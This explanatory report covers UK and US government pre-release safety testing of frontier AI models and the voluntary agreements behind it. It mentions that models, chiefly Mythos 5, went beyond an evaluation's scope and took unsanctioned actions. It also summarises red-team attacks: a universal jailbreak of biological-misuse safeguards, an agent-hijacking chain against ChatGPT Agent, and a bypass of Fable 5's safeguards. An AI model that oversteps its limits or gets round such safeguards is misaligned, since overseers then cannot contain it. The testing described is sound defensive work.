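After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would tighten controls on internet access, which staff would have to justify each time. It would monitor evaluations as they ran and be able to block actions outside their scope. It would also redesign the evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that the intended solution works.

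On 1 October, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity. It called this the first phase of the work. By early December it was reporting cyber results again, and Kovacs (2026) wrote in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

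## The voluntary agreements behind the testing and how they held up

No law required Anthropic to give CAISI or AISI this access. Each body had its own agreement with the company, and either side could end it.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

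Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda aren't legally binding. NIST summarised the terms but did not include the text. Its summary leaves out how early the institute gets a model, how long it may test and what happens if a company refuses.

The British terms are even less clear. AISI has existed since 2023, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes its testing of unreleased models as voluntary. Anthropic mentions "respective agreements" with the two bodies in its post but doesn't give the terms of either.

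Both institutes changed their names during the testing. In February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be dropping bias and discrimination as priorities, and that it was unclear who else would deal with them. The US institute became CAISI in June. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* describes a shift from safety towards national security, innovation and American leadership in standards.

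NIST's announcements show the same shift. In 2024, NIST presented the agreements as a way to advance safe and trustworthy AI and build on an executive order by President Biden. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described CAISI's task as protecting the private sector and American AI innovations from security risks. The change mattered less for the work on Claude's classifiers than for research on bias, because weapons are a security concern under either framing.

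### Who decides what the public learns

Anthropic itself told the public what the testers had found in Claude. The AI Security Institute welcomed the post the same day but gave no results. NIST's notice came 13 days later and referred readers to the companies' posts. Both bodies would probably have objected to a false account, so their endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic's was accurate, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic left out any serious weaknesses.

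In 2026, AISI published its own accounts of its automated attack on the classifiers and the July incident. Its silence on results in September 2025 therefore did not reflect a general rule against publishing, though neither side has explained who decides in each case whether to publish.

OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as Anthropic. It describes two weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user on a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

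CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block them. Its team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

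AISI's part of the work was closer to what it did for Anthropic. From May 2025 it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described faults in OpenAI's product setup that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many moderation alerts while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned a real attacker who triggered that many alerts.

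OpenAI's post gives more checkable detail than Anthropic's. It identifies the body behind each set of findings, the product and the months of testing, and it gives a success rate and a repair time. Anthropic provides none of these for its five findings. Some of the difference comes from the subject, since engineers can fix a software flaw in a day but can't as easily show that a classifier will catch every variation of a jailbreak. OpenAI gives no success rates for biological misuse either. It doesn't say how many hours AISI spent testing those safeguards, though it reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing.

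Even OpenAI's figures are supported only by its own statements. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had first dismissed the two flaws as useless, while OpenAI says that was CAISI's view. A short technical note from CAISI would have settled which account is correct.

Anthropic could also report government tests in its system cards, the documents it issues with new models. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 covers all third-party assessments in less than a page. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its general section on external testing names no government body. That section says that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside testers' results informed its launch decision. The opening summary names METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Readers learned from the press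 that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before release, which neither passage mentions.

### The case for and against voluntary testing

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. CAISI's predecessor reached one with Anthropic less than a year after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. More than two years after that agreement, Congress had still not passed a law on testing. Voluntary agreements also suit work that depends on companies being candid. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to write one that makes engineers explain which parts of their defences worry them. OpenAI's staff met AISI about once a week and built special configurations in response to AISI's findings.

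Like Anthropic, OpenAI praises sustained work and government expertise. That expertise proved useful when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent by combining conventional hacking with attacks on AI models. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute in 2024, called the agreements "just the start" but an important milestone.

All this shows that cooperation is valuable, but not that it must be voluntary. A law could require some testing and leave companies free to share more. The main risk is that companies facing penalties would share only what the law required, and nobody yet has evidence on how large that effect would be.

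The main objection to voluntary agreements is that a company can stop taking part. Testers who need its goodwill to get access to the next model also have a reason to avoid embarrassing it over the last one. A bad result has no automatic consequences. NIST's summary of the memoranda describes feedback to the companies but mentions no power to delay a release.

A company that lends out an unreleased model also has to trust the testers to report problems promptly. According to OpenAI, AISI told it on 3 August 2026, six days after AISI's staff had stopped the test runs, that OpenAI's models had gone beyond the test's scope.

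### Washington takes a larger role

CAISI's position looked stronger in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). It had also renegotiated its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so the terms NIST described in 2024 may no longer apply.

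The following month, the government put pressure on Anthropic outside those agreements. After the Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass was not a jailbreak that removed the model's guardrails. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

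A yes-or-no definition of "jailbreak" works badly in a dispute like this, because nearly every model has some narrow bypass. Anthropic's severity scale is meant to improve on this, and the company already uses it in its September system card, where it reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A shared scale would let a government decide in advance how severe a weakness must be before it restricts a model. Someone other than the developer would have to do the grading for this to work, and the card contains only Anthropic's own judgement.

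The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Early access had begun as a voluntary offer in 2024, but now it was part of what it took to get a product back on the market.

President Trump also signed an executive order in June to create a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. Later that month, while the White House was asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the company's executives said that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. A source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*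 (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

Semafor called the new reviews "nominally voluntary". In July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most advanced models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies took part voluntarily. That may be legally accurate, but a company that had just lost its main product for weeks would have had good reason to agree.

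CAISI did not clearly gain from any of this. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI would continue evaluating models for other agencies, but it was unclear whether it could publish the findings. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

In August the administration finished its framework for evaluating advanced models and decided to share the details only with the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allies such as Britain would have to guess how it worked.

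### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. IT Pro, drawing on a *Financial Times* report, called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

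In a calmer public reply, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Anthropic did not answer IT Pro's questions. In its launch announcement, the company said the model was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners quickly.

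AISI still had some access to the model through Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public at the same time with identical weights and stricter safeguards. AISI could test Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but it would have had none of the advantages described in the 2025 post. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI also missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

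On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same reason. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help whoever gets it first to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. It is a weaker reason for withholding the model from a close ally's testers, who would be looking for faults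 in its safeguards.

The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict that, although US agencies may have finished testing the model first. A rule that US agencies go first can still exclude AISI in practice. If the US review fills the 30 days before a launch, AISI must either ask the company to delay or start testing after the model is public.

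The White House's request explains Anthropic's decision to withhold the next version better than retaliation does. Anthropic withheld it soon after AISI published its report on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, but none of these reports contains evidence that the decision was retaliation.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), also from Reuters, describes this as a softer US stance on international safety work. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

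Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would test the most powerful models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that the *Telegraph* credited the change to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan was "very confident" about access to the latest models but did not promise it would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The government was also preparing to call for international regulation, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

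Narayan's caution seems right. Stan describes no written guarantee and names no model that AISI received after the reversal. AISI's early December results on OpenAI models show that it was testing again, but they don't show whether it had those models before release.

The dispute also showed that voluntary testing is vulnerable to pressure from a government that is not a party to the agreements, a risk critics miss when they worry about a company withdrawing. A stronger contract between AISI and Anthropic might not have helped if Washington had still objected.

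### Proposals for compulsory testing

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already sits, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so a bad test result could stop a release.

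Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which comes closest to requiring the deep access that government testers had in 2025. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

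An American regulator would not by itself secure Britain's access. It could make the problem of September 2026 more common if companies had to wait for its decision before showing a model to anyone abroad. Congress would need to provide for sharing with allied testers, or the two governments would need their own agreement.

Compulsory testing is also some way off. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take another 18 months to start.
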